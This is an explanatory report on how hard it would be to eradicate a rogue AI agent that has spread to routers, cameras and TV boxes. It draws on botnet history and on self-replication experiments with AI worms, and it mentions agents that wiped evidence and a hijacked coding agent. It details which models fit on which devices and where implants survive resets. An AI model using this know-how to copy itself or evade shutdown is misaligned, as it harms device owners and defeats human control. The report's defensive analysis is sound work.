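# Removing a rogue AI agent from embedded and unpatchable devices

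## What eradication means and why small devices make it hard

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts over time without anyone's authorisation and that no one can readily stop. No such agent is publicly known to have escaped human control and gained a hold on routers, cameras, TV boxes or other small devices. The nearest evidence on what it would take to remove one comes from human-written malware, which has been spreading among these devices since at least 2008 and which defenders have tried many times to clear away.

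*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) counts two types of rogue activity as having already happened, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment. It lists full escape as still hypothetical, though perhaps near. ABC News reported in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that runaway agents reached the internet in the summer of 2026 and coordinated there in at least one instance. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that agents under test, running on Anthropic's Mythos model, had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence (Fortune, 2026).

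Two other cases are closer to the subject. *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a Russian hacker who told Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line AI agent, that he was an authorised security tester, and used it to build a small network of hijacked machines. That agent had a human operator. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that appeared in October 2026, searched for language models exposed to the internet and recruited other agents into a cryptomining operation. Targeting those models is still quite different from keeping a lasting hold on routers and cameras.

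Specialists dispute how likely the full scenario is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents could take over the internet "with a persistent botnet" within six to twelve months. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collected the doubts of security professionals. The most concrete came from Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who argued that an ordinary botnet costs little to keep running, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power, which gives defenders a way to restrain it. A month later Anthropic published experiments on self-copying models and wrote that such a replicator would be hard to shut down because "there's no centralized point to shut off". Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes earlier experiments that the research group Palisade ran in a controlled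 network. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post. Martin was responding to the suggestion of an immediate crisis, which is a separate matter from whether anyone could remove such an agent from devices once it was there. The history of ordinary malware helps answer that second question.

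### Devices, firmware and updates

An embedded device is a computer built into a product for a fixed job. Routers and the controllers that run factory pumps are examples. According to Angrishi (2017), in *Turning Internet of Things(IoT) into Internet of Vulnerabilities (IoV)*, internet-connected embedded devices tend to have little memory, a small permanent store that mostly holds the operating system, an ARM or MIPS processor, and some version of Linux, and they rarely have a screen or any other interface of their own. Without an interface, an infection is hard to notice, because most malware on these devices has little or no effect on how they perform. The owner of an infected camera, for example, is unlikely to see anything wrong with it.

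Firmware is the software stored in a device that starts it and runs its hardware. To repair a flaw in it, the maker normally writes a new version, which the device copies over the old one. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed machines, explains in *Mirai and Its Heirs* that consumer firmware usually comes as a single block with the maker's digital signature on it. An owner therefore generally cannot replace a faulty component on its own, even after identifying it. The fix has to come from the maker, and releases stop when support ends. Old components can then stay in use for many years. The developers of Boa, a small web server, discontinued it in 2005, but Censys still counted more than 500,000 hosts running it in July 2026. Boa often gets into products through the software kits that chip suppliers give device makers, and a maker may not know it is there.

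An unpatchable device is one that no update can in practice repair. The reason often lies outside the hardware. The maker may have ended support or never written an update. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, a study of a large outbreak in 2016, Antonakakis, April and colleagues warn that the end of support can leave hundreds of thousands of devices in use with no protection. If the maker has gone out of business and the device accepts only signed firmware, there may be nobody left who can sign an update.

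In other cases a good update exists but never reaches the device. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that these devices carry no public indication of who owns them and that there is no established channel for reaching the owner. *Preparing for the next large-scale IoT botnet attack* (2021), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, notes that the user has physical access to the device but cannot see what happens inside it, while the maker can sometimes see this but has no physical access. It adds that outsourcing of hardware or software brings in further parties. An owner who does get a warning may ignore it because the device still works.

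Two further reasons have more to do with the devices themselves. Some start-up code sits in memory that can be written only once, at the factory, so no later update can fix a flaw in it. Some devices also cannot safely be turned off, yet installing an update usually requires a restart. A water plant's operator, for example, may have no safe time for one.

### Mirai

A botnet is a group of infected devices directed by one operator, who sends them instructions through a command channel. In the simplest arrangement, the devices all connect to a server that the operator controls. Mirai, which spread in 2016, worked this way. According to Censys, its creators, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, sold protection for Minecraft servers against attacks that they launched themselves.

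The malware spread through infected devices that tried internet addresses at random, looking for other devices that still had a common factory password. They reported each success to a server, and a separate program then installed the malware. Antonakakis and colleagues tracked the growth by monitoring traffic to a block of 4.7 million addresses. The first scan came from a single address on 1 August 2016. The botnet itself appeared a few hours later and infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and about 65,000 in its first 20 hours. The total stayed between 200,000 and 300,000 in September, reached 600,000 at the end of November, and had fallen to roughly 100,000 by late February 2017.

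The operators used these weak machines to knock targets offline by flooding them with traffic. In September, an attack of 623 gigabits per second hit the blog of Brian Krebs, a journalist who had been reporting on the attack-for-hire trade. An October attack on Dyn, which looked up internet addresses for large websites, disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter, among other sites. According to Censys, a variant that targeted home routers in late November took more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline.

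By then there was more than one Mirai botnet, because one of Mirai's creators had posted the source code on a hackers' forum at the end of September. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 clusters of command servers with no infrastructure in common. Some of the operators were clearly rivals, since Mirai botnets had attacked 47 of 484 command server addresses. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in 2017 and 2018, but that did not stop the copies. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025), by Famera, Hilger and colleagues, describes how later variants such as Satori, Mukashi and Moobot combined the old code with attacks on newer flaws. The internet company Cloudflare still ranked Mirai traffic as the third most common type of network-layer flooding attack in the first quarter of 2025.

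Mirai was easy to remove from any one device because a restart erased it. But the restart didn't change the factory password, and many other infected devices were still trying it, so the device could be infected again.

### Containment and eradication

Security teams usually divide the response to an intrusion into detection, containment, eradication and recovery. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Eradication then deals with whatever would let the intruder persist or return: the malware, the accounts it took over and the flaws it used to get in. Recovery restores normal service from clean backups or rebuilt systems. According to the guidance, the hardware of every compromised system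 may need to be replaced if the intruder is highly sophisticated and the full scope of its tactics is unknown.

Containing a rogue agent would mean stopping its spread and the harm it does while copies may still exist. Eradicating it would mean removing every full copy and every foothold from which it could return. A full copy is the agent's model weights and supporting software, able to run without help from another machine. A foothold is access to a device, or a small program on it, that serves an agent running elsewhere. Ten thousand footholds may do nothing if no agent is left to use them, but one overlooked full copy on a machine able to run it could be enough for the agent to start again. A contained agent therefore remains a threat, and Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, observes that lifting containment before neutralising the threat puts the response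 back at the start.

Epidemiological models make the difference between containment and eradication more precise. *Internet malware propagation* (Ghosh and Kumar, 2026) uses the number of further devices that one infected device infects in a wholly vulnerable network. Small outbreaks die out when this number is below one and can grow when it is above one. Cleaning devices faster lowers the number, as does having fewer vulnerable devices. Containment roughly means keeping it below one. Eradication means that no device is infected, and the equations only approach that state, so they can't be used to date the last infection. The model also allows cleaned devices to become vulnerable again when owners reinstall the software and don't protect it. The default parameter values are illustrative, but such reinstallation does happen in practice.

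A takedown in March 2026 shows the difference in practice. US authorities disrupted the command servers of several botnets, including Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai, and its offshoot Kimwolf, but left the vulnerable devices as they were. Censys found that only 9% of Aisuru's reported server addresses stayed active, yet within four months the reported infrastructure was more than twice its size before the operation. The Aisuru figures come from a public list to which anyone can submit, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Kimwolf broke up into more than 20 competing botnets. Over the same period, Nokia's Deepfield team counted an increase in the number of devices taking part in attacks each day, from about 1 million to 8 or 9 million.

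NIST's stages also depend on an organisation being able to list, isolate and rebuild its own computers. Nelson and colleagues, who write for such an organisation, warn that a superficial search for other affected machines may let an incident continue unnoticed indefinitely. No one has a list of all the world's cameras and routers, or the authority to act on one.

### No single fix

Researchers call this population of devices heterogeneous, and its variety makes more work for a defender. Antonakakis and colleagues traced the passwords in Mirai's code to 84 different devices or vendors. The malware had versions for several processor families and infected products from companies including Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik. Firmware for one model will generally not run on another and may wreck it, so each model needs an update that its own maker has built, tested and signed. Mirai,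 by contrast, needed only one weakness that many products shared, and it succeeded partly because its behaviour was simple enough to work on nearly any device.

Even choosing the right fix can be impossible from a distance, because responders may not be able to tell what the device is. Antonakakis and colleagues examined 1.8 million responses from infected addresses and could identify a device type, model or maker in less than a third of them. Cleanup was also harder because the devices and the targets were often in different countries. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam held 41.5% of the infections at the September peak, while half of the targets, excluding attacks on whole blocks of addresses, were in the United States. The people with the strongest reason to want the devices cleaned mostly had no legal power over them and no dealings with their owners.

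Mirai's infections were concentrated in relatively few networks, with 44.3% in ten networks and 78.6% in a hundred. Deutsche Telekom could update its customers' routers remotely and quickly did so. The count at Telefónica Colombia fell by 98.5% in five months, which suggests that the company intervened. Cooperation from a hundred network operators would help greatly with containment, but eradication also requires reaching the remaining fifth of infections, scattered across all the other networks.

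To clear an agent out of devices like these, defenders would have to learn how much of it a device can hold and what survives a reset. They would then have to cut the devices off from whatever sends them instructions, clean or replace machines that belong to other people, and keep those machines clean. The agent might change its methods in the meantime, and afterwards defenders would have to find a way to verify that no copy was left. If that failed, governments would have to decide whether to shut down networks or power, or to use other AI systems against the agent.

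## How much of an AI agent fits on a small device

An AI agent entrenched in a router or TV box could be running a full copy of itself there, or only using the device as a foothold for a model running elsewhere. Which is possible depends largely on the device's memory. A model good enough to break into other machines takes up gigabytes, and most routers and cameras have a few hundred megabytes.

### Full copies and footholds

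A full copy of an AI agent includes the language model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), the software that runs the model to produce output (inference), and the program that turns that output into actions. The weights make up most of the model's size. Cutting the machine's internet connection keeps the agent from reaching other devices, but the agent keeps running and could start spreading again once someone reconnects the machine. To end it, someone has to erase the copy or take the machine out of service.

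A foothold can be tiny because it contains no model and only follows instructions sent from elsewhere. The cameras infected by Mirai were footholds for human operators. Once defenders switch off the machine running an agent's model, its footholds receive no more instructions, but the devices remain vulnerable to other attackers, including another copy of the same agent. Finding the model is therefore the most urgent job when the infected devices are only footholds. If they hold full copies of the agent, defenders have to treat every infected device as a possible source of new copies.

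*Personality self-replicators* discusses agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a small set of text files and an open-source framework that calls a language model. Such an agent can reproduce by copying only the text files, whereas current frontier models would find it quite difficult to copy their own weights out without permission and run elsewhere. But the agent depends more on outside resources. The text files would fit on almost any router, though the framework might not. Even if both fit, the router would not hold a full copy of the agent, because the model runs elsewhere. A company that hosts the model can stop the agent by closing the account it uses, at least until the agent gets access to another model.

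Open-weight models, which anyone can download, complicate the idea of removing "every copy" of an agent. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic's report on its experiments with self-copying models, Zhou and Freeman (2026) note that an AI worm could carry its weights along or download them again from a public site. Nobody could delete every copy of a popular open-weight model, and there would be little point in trying, since most people who have it are doing nothing wrong. Defenders would instead have to remove the agent's own instructions, notes and supporting software wherever these could reach a model to run on.

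### The memory a model needs

The space that a model's weights take up follows from a simple rule:

bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model's advertised size is its number of parameters, which are, for practical purposes, its weights. Developers commonly release models at 16 bits per weight. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a form of quantisation, cuts the storage needed to a quarter but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. At 4 bits, a model with 9 billion parameters needs 9 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4.5 billion bytes, or about 4.5 GB, and a model with 27 billion needs about 13.5 GB. At 16 bits, the same models need 18 GB and 54 GB.

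The largest models are far too big for any small device. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model takes up 2,500 GB, enough to fill more than thirty of the 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs) used in data centres. A frontier model could still control compromised household devices, but it would have to run in a data centre, where the operator has a better chance of noticing it and switching it off.

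The rule gives a minimum. A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on and for the inference software, and the device needs some for its ordinary job. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, quantised to 4 bits, on a cheap single-board computer with 4 GB of memory. By the rule it needs 0.5 GB, but the file was 768 MB, probably because some of the weights were stored at higher precision, and memory use peaked at about 1.3 GB. The 4-billion-parameter version needs 2 GB by the rule, but Saxton's script estimated that it would need 3.6 GB in practice. The board had only 3 GB spare, so the script did not start the model.

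The table compares the size of 4-bit models with the memory of common devices. The ranges are typical of products on sale, but individual devices can fall outside them.

| Device | Typical memory | 1 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security camera | 64–512 MB | No | No | No |
| Home router | 64 MB–1 GB | Rarely | No | No |
| Android TV box | 1–4 GB | On the larger ones | No | No |
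| Phone | 4–16 GB | Yes | With 8 GB or more | Hardly ever |
| Machine with one GPU | 8–80 GB on the GPU | Yes | Yes | With 24 GB or more |

Cameras and most routers can serve as little more than footholds. A TV box can hold a full copy of a very small model. Useful agents start to fit on good phones and on computers with a GPU, including many gaming PCs.

A model that fits on a small device may still be too weak to pose a threat. Saxton gave the 1-billion-parameter model six short prompts, and it passed six of eight checks. It followed three plain rules and correctly turned "about a third" into 33%. But it wrapped one command in formatting it had been told not to use, and when asked to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of permitted devices, it produced the command instead of refusing. These were one-step tasks, whereas an agent spreading through a network has to get a long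 series of steps right, often on machines it has never encountered.

### Why speed matters as well

Models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text averaging somewhat less than an English word. To produce each token, the processor has to read through the weights that the model uses, so the speed at which it can fetch data from memory sets an upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ bytes read per token

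Saxton's board generated about 13 tokens per second with a 768 MB model, which implies it was reading roughly 10 GB per second from memory. At that rate, a 4.5 GB model would generate about two tokens per second, if the board had enough memory for it. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre GPU, can read about 2,000 GB per second, so it could generate at most about 150 tokens per second with a 13.5 GB model.

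A model too large for one device's memory can be split across several. Zhou and Freeman's team at Anthropic ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory each. Even at 4 bits per parameter, the model's weights take up 13 GB, more than three times the memory of one box, so each box ran a piece of the model. Together, the boxes ran the model at 0.39 tokens per second.

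Together, the 15 boxes produce one token every two and a half seconds. An agent that has to explore an unfamiliar machine and recover from mistakes could plausibly output 100,000 tokens during a task, which would take the boxes about three days. Saxton's board would take a little over two hours with its much weaker model, and a GPU writing 100 tokens per second would take 17 minutes.

The delay probably comes more from the network between the boxes than from their processors. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) gives the model's full name as Gemma4-26B-A4B. "A4B" indicates that the model uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, so the processors have much less data to read. But the boxes still have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token.

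Splitting the model also makes the agent easier to stop. The 15 boxes held only one full copy between them. In a plain split like this, unplugging a single box removes part of the model, and the rest can't run without it.

A slow agent gives defenders more time. If it needs three days to work out how to get into a new device, the owner may have restarted or updated the device by then. Inference also strains a device more than ordinary botnet malware does. Saxton's board warmed from 54 to 68 degrees while it ran the model on up to three processor cores. The board kept doing its normal job, so the heat and load would be a clue to someone measuring them, but probably not to an ordinary owner.

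### Whether small models can set themselves up

A model can run across TV boxes once someone has set everything up. Zhou and Freeman also tested whether models could do the setup. A model with 9 billion parameters got inference working on 8 of 9 types of hardware. A model that can figure out an unfamiliar device on its own would depend less than Mirai did on a weakness that many products share.

The next experiment combined the steps. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the researchers built a firewalled network of eight cloud machines, each running software that imitates an Android device. They started an AI worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials.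 No other open-weight model tested completed the full cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

Nolan reports that the first generation of small models succeeded at the setup task 45% of the time, and that later generations, which could read notes written by earlier copies, succeeded up to 84% of the time. This improvement did not require changing the weights. An agent of this kind could therefore get better as it spread, and any notes that survived a partial clean-up might help it recover.

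The eight-machine result is limited evidence about small devices, because the imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server. In that experiment, shutting down that server would have stopped the spread, regardless of which smaller models the worm had already installed. The devices also had an open port that required no login, so the researchers described the success rate as an upper bound on real-world success.

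Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected more broadly, writing that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not support the headline. According to Nolan, he noted that the team had used its own software to start the AI agents, had given them direct orders to copy themselves, and had purposely set up the target machines with no password. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and *The Register*'s Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

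Kurtzer is right that the test provided no evidence about breaking in. The fact that the agent was told to spread matters less for removal, because a defender facing thousands of infected devices has the same work to do either way.

Anthropic's forecast assumes that small open-weight models keep improving at their historical rate. On that assumption, Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that one will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and they think small self-copying models may be possible soon after. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If the number doubled every three days, an agent that began on one device would need about two months to reach a million, a far slower start than Mirai's. Anthropic still advised people to harden their systems and "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay",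 as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

A 30-billion-parameter model that matched GLM-5.2 would still need 15 GB at 4 bits, and even a 9-billion-parameter one would be too big for a 4 GB TV box. Either would have to run on a better machine or be spread across several boxes at a speed similar to what Anthropic measured. An agent could run at a usable speed on a single cheap box only if a model of perhaps 2 or 3 billion parameters were that capable. Small models have improved quickly enough that this could happen, but Anthropic's estimate does not include a date for it.

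### Weak devices that borrow a stronger model

An agent doesn't need a model on every device if some of the machines it captures are powerful enough to run one for the rest. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental worm that researchers at the University of Toronto and other institutions built on this principle. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that stood in for servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU with 80 GB of memory, and no human intervened after the launch.

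On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and installed working copies of its software on 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. Single attempts often failed, but Guan and colleagues attribute the worm's success to persistence, because other copies kept returning to difficult targets until an attempt succeeded.

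When the worm captured a machine with a suitable GPU, it installed the language model there, so that machine held a full copy of the agent. Weaker machines received only the agent's software and sent requests to the model on a GPU machine. If that machine became overloaded or went offline, the requests went to another. This let most of the network take part in an attack that few of its machines could have carried out alone. Although each weaker machine ran its own instance of the agent software, it counts as a foothold under this report's definitions because it could do nothing useful without a model elsewhere.

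The weak machines have no model of their own, so disabling every GPU machine they can reach would leave them unable to reason. Guan and colleagues conclude that disabling "any subset" of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm, because the survivors would share out the work and could reinfect cleaned machines, but this is too strong if it means literally any subset. Still, the defenders of one network may not be able to disable every GPU machine the worm uses. At the start of each run, the worm relied on GPU machines outside the target network for its reasoning, which represented machines it had captured earlier. A company could therefore switch off every GPU it owned and still have infected devices taking instructions from someone else's. The same difficulty applies to takedowns.

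The arrangement gives some support to Rob T. Lee's argument that an AI swarm's need for computing power offers defenders a way to restrain it. Machines with a large GPU are far less common than cameras and routers, and their owners are more likely to keep records of what runs on them. They are not rare, though, since the two kinds of GPU that the Toronto team used belong to classes that have shipped in the millions over the past four years.

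Palisade Research had tested full copies on GPU machines a month earlier. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a test server and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there in 81% of attempts. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in 33%. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, ran on one GPU and copied itself. In a separate test, a chain of Qwen copies spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

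### How far the tests resemble real networks

Unlike Anthropic's experiment, the Toronto and Palisade experiments included breaking into machines, but the researchers had planted the flaws. Every machine in the Toronto network had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit. Guan and colleagues call this density artificial, since a real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. The 61.8% is therefore a share of vulnerable machines only, and the worm still failed to spread to about 13 of the 33 on average. Palisade's servers each had one easily exploited flaw and no further layers of defence.

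The networks were also undefended. The Toronto machines ran no software to detect or block an intruder, and no staff were there to disconnect an infected machine. In remarks quoted by Futurism, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He valued the research but thought the outcome might look much less frightening in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. By contrast, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, said the point at which nobody could shut down a rogue AI was approaching fast.

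O'Reilly's objection is stronger for some machines than for others. An agent needs large GPUs to run a capable model, and the company servers that have them are often monitored. Almost nobody monitors a TV box in a living room, or a gaming PC with a GPU big enough for a mid-sized model. Some TV boxes are infected before they are sold.

The tests may also have understated the threat in one respect. As a sensible precaution, the Toronto team gave its worm no means of hiding and no features to make it harder to remove. The experiment therefore measured how far such a worm can spread when it isn't hiding and nobody is looking for it. It did not test how the worm, or the people trying to remove it, would fare in a real clean-up.

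In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts told Live Science that modern models are huge and that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. This is a good argument about large models. A 122-billion-parameter model, the size that Claude Opus 4.6 copied in Palisade's test, takes up 244 GB at 16 bits per parameter. A 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, however, takes up only 4.5 GB, about as much as a high-definition film. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second could send it in half an hour. A foothold is even smaller, and its arrival would be very hard to distinguish from a household's ordinary traffic.

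## What survives a restart, a reset and new firmware

To remove a foothold from a device, defenders have to erase the code that maintains it, and how they do that depends on where the code is stored. Working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Permanent storage keeps the owner's settings and the firmware, including the boot code, which runs first when the device starts. Some machines also contain smaller computers with their own firmware, such as the controller inside a disk. Code at these deeper levels usually takes more work to remove, and fewer people can do it.

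The chip that holds a PC's boot code typically stores 16 to 32 MB, less than a hundredth of what even a 9-billion-parameter model needs. An agent could therefore keep an implant (malicious code that preserves access to a device) on the chip, but not a full copy of itself. Its model would have to sit on a disk or in similar storage, which defenders can erase. But if they missed the implant, the agent could use it to regain access and reinstall the model.

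### Working memory

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, noted in 2018 that most malware on small devices disappears when the device restarts. Mirai is the best-known example. An owner can restart a device by unplugging it and plugging it back in, and internet providers can often restart the routers they supply remotely.

A restart would also stop a language model running on a TV box, but the model's weights would remain in the box's permanent storage. The agent would resume if it had set the box to launch it at start-up.

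Restarting a device destroys any evidence in its memory. In September 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued *ED 25-03*, an emergency directive about hacked Cisco firewalls. It gave federal agencies until the end of the next day to submit copies of the firewalls' memory. If CISA found an infection, the affected agency had to disconnect the firewall but leave it switched on. Responders to a rogue agent would have a similar reason to wait, because an infected router's memory might contain the address of the machine running the model. Responders could copy the memory of a sample of devices before restarting the rest.

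### Stored settings and files

Malware that saves itself in a device's settings or files can start again after every restart. The best-documented case is VPNFilter, which infected home and small-office routers and network storage devices. Cisco Talos announced it in May 2018, estimating that it had infected at least 500,000 devices in at least 54 countries since 2016 or earlier. Talos published before finishing its research because infections in Ukraine had jumped twice that month and it feared an attack there.

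VPNFilter had a small loader that survived restarts and downloaded the main program. The main program and its add-ons ran only in memory, so a restart cleared them, but the loader could download them again. The main program could copy files and run commands, and one add-on captured website passwords from passing traffic. Some versions could also disable the device by damaging its firmware, and Talos was confident that the operators could do this to most of the devices they controlled.

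The loader first checked pictures on the image-sharing site Photobucket to find the server that held the main program, and then tried a backup domain. If both failed, it listened for a message from the operators. On 23 May 2018 the FBI seized the backup domain under a court order, and Photobucket had to take down the accounts with the pictures. The FBI's *Foreign Cyber Actors Target Home and Office Routers and Networked Devices Worldwide* then advised every owner of a home or small-office router to restart it.

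When the Justice Department announced the seizure, it explained that this appeal was also meant to identify as many infected devices as possible before the operators realised what had happened. After a restart, the loader would try to download the main program again but reach an FBI server instead. The server would record the device's internet address, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, would pass it to internet providers and national response teams.

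Shadowserver's *VPNFilter* (2018) warned that the loader kept listening after a restart, so the operators could still take control by contacting a device directly, though at greater risk of exposing themselves. Shadowserver concluded that owners needed new firmware to deal with the malware fully. Talos had advised a factory reset as well as a restart, but promised only that this would remove the main program and the add-ons. A reset should also remove a loader kept among the settings if it erases that part of storage, but whether it does varies by model.

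The FBI's server was a sinkhole, a server that defenders run to receive connections meant for the operator. According to Shadowserver (2022), the number of addresses contacting it peaked at 14,966 on 24 July 2018. In January 2021, Trend Micro, a security company that studied the remaining infections with Shadowserver, still counted 5,447. These daily counts can't be compared directly with the estimate of 500,000, which covered all infected devices. They also miss devices whose internet provider blocked the seized domain.

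Shadowserver then sent the 5,447 devices a message in the form the loader was listening for, and 363 of them contacted Shadowserver's server in response. More than two years after the seizure, anyone who understood the malware could still have taken over those 363 devices. As a precaution, Trend Micro and Shadowserver prepared a new sinkhole reply that would keep infected devices from falling back to listening for such messages.

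Netgear and MikroTik told customers that updated firmware would remove the malware. But the owner usually had to find the right file on the maker's website, check that it was genuine and load it onto the router. Many people got their router from their internet provider and had no password for its settings, so they couldn't install the firmware. Trend Micro expected the remaining infections to last until the devices were replaced.

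A factory reset is easier for an owner, since many devices have a button for it. It erases the settings the device needs to get online, so a provider that resets a router remotely may lose contact with it. It also restores the original password, so the owner has to set a new one before the device is exposed to the internet again.

### The firmware image

A factory reset changes the settings but normally keeps the installed firmware, so it can't remove malware that is part of that firmware. Some TV boxes are sold with malware already in their firmware. Attackers can also add it later, as they did with Cyclops Blink, the successor to VPNFilter. Shadowserver describes Cyclops Blink as arriving in what looked like a legitimate update.

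The usual remedy is to install clean firmware, but some updates replace only part of what is on the device. In April 2026 CISA (2026) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an analysis of Firestarter, an implant on Cisco firewalls that survived both restarts and firmware updates. The attackers had broken in through flaws that Cisco fixed in September 2025. If a firewall was already infected, installing the fix closed the flaws but left the implant in place, so the attackers could return without using those flaws again.

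Cisco said the implant was in the base operating system underneath the firewall software. The company strongly recommended reimaging, which means wiping the device and installing the whole system from a clean copy. Customers with a confirmed infection also had to replace their passwords, certificates and keys, since the attackers might have stolen them.

Pulling out the power cord was a simpler way to remove Firestarter. The device's own shutdown and restart commands did not remove it, probably because software the attackers had already compromised carries out those commands, whereas a power cut stops everything at once. Cisco advised against relying on a power cut because it can corrupt the disk.

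FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, nevertheless told cloud providers to unplug all their public-facing firewalls of the affected types within six days, including those with no sign of infection. A data centre has staff who can do that, but someone would have to visit a camera on a lamp post or a router in a locked flat to unplug it.

### Boot code

Boot code loads the rest of the firmware. Many updates don't change the boot code, because a device with damaged boot code may never start again. Malware there can therefore survive the installation of a new operating system and restore files that defenders have deleted.

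*LoJax* (2018), a report by the security company ESET, describes the first such implant that researchers had found in real use on PCs with UEFI, the modern boot firmware. ESET linked it to Sednit, also called Fancy Bear, the group that the Justice Department held responsible for VPNFilter. The attackers mostly targeted government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. ESET confirmed at least one case in which the attackers had written the implant to the chip that holds the boot code.

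When an infected PC started, the LoJax implant placed a malicious program on the Windows disk. Reinstalling Windows or replacing the disk didn't help. To remove LoJax, someone had to rewrite the firmware chip. An update from the maker could do this if it replaced the whole boot area. Otherwise a technician had to reprogram the chip, which ESET considered unsuitable for an average owner, or replace the motherboard.

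The security company Kaspersky reported a similar implant, MoonBounce, in January 2022. It was also stored in the boot chip, but the malware it launched ran only in memory, leaving nothing on the disk for a scanner to find. Kaspersky had seen it on only one machine. Both implants were rare, and neither infected routers or cameras. But gaming PCs and servers have the same kind of chip, and they can hold a full copy of a capable agent.

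Boot-code implants have also appeared on network equipment. Cisco (2025) analysed firmware from hacked ASA 5500-X firewalls and found that the attackers had altered the boot code in some cases. The NCSC's *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025) calls this implant RayInitiator and confirms that it survived restarts and firmware upgrades. The attackers used it to load a second program, Line Viper, into memory.

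Cisco's remedy did not require opening the firewall's case. When an affected model starts with the corrected software, the software checks the boot code, removes the implant if it is there, records the removal in a file and restarts. Cisco then advised customers who suspected an infection to reset the firewall to factory settings and set it up again with new passwords and keys.

That remedy depended on months of work on one implant, and Cisco promises only that it removes the implant seen in this campaign. An agent that used several implants could force the maker to repeat the analysis for each. The maker also has to be willing to support old hardware. Support for three of the six affected models ended on 30 September, five days after Cisco's announcement, and had already ended for the other three. CISA told federal agencies to disconnect these models permanently, even if they showed no sign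 of infection, with exceptions for critical needs.

If there is no such software, a technician has to open each device and reprogram its chip with special equipment. At an hour per device, 500,000 devices would take about 250 people a full year. Replacing cheap routers would make more sense.

### Disk controllers and management chips

A disk drive contains a small processor with its own firmware, separate from the files stored on the drive. In 2015 Kaspersky reported that attackers it called the Equation Group had tools to reprogram this firmware on drives from several large makers, though it found very few victims. The implant survived formatting and reinstalling the operating system. Kaspersky also warned that most drives let a computer write to the firmware but not read it back, so defenders could not check whether a drive was infected. The practical remedy is to replace the drive.

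Many servers also have a management controller, a chip that lets administrators restart the server or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main machine is off. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant in the management controllers of HP servers. It blocked firmware updates while making them appear to have succeeded. To remove an implant like this, defenders have to rewrite the chip without relying on the infected firmware, or replace the board.

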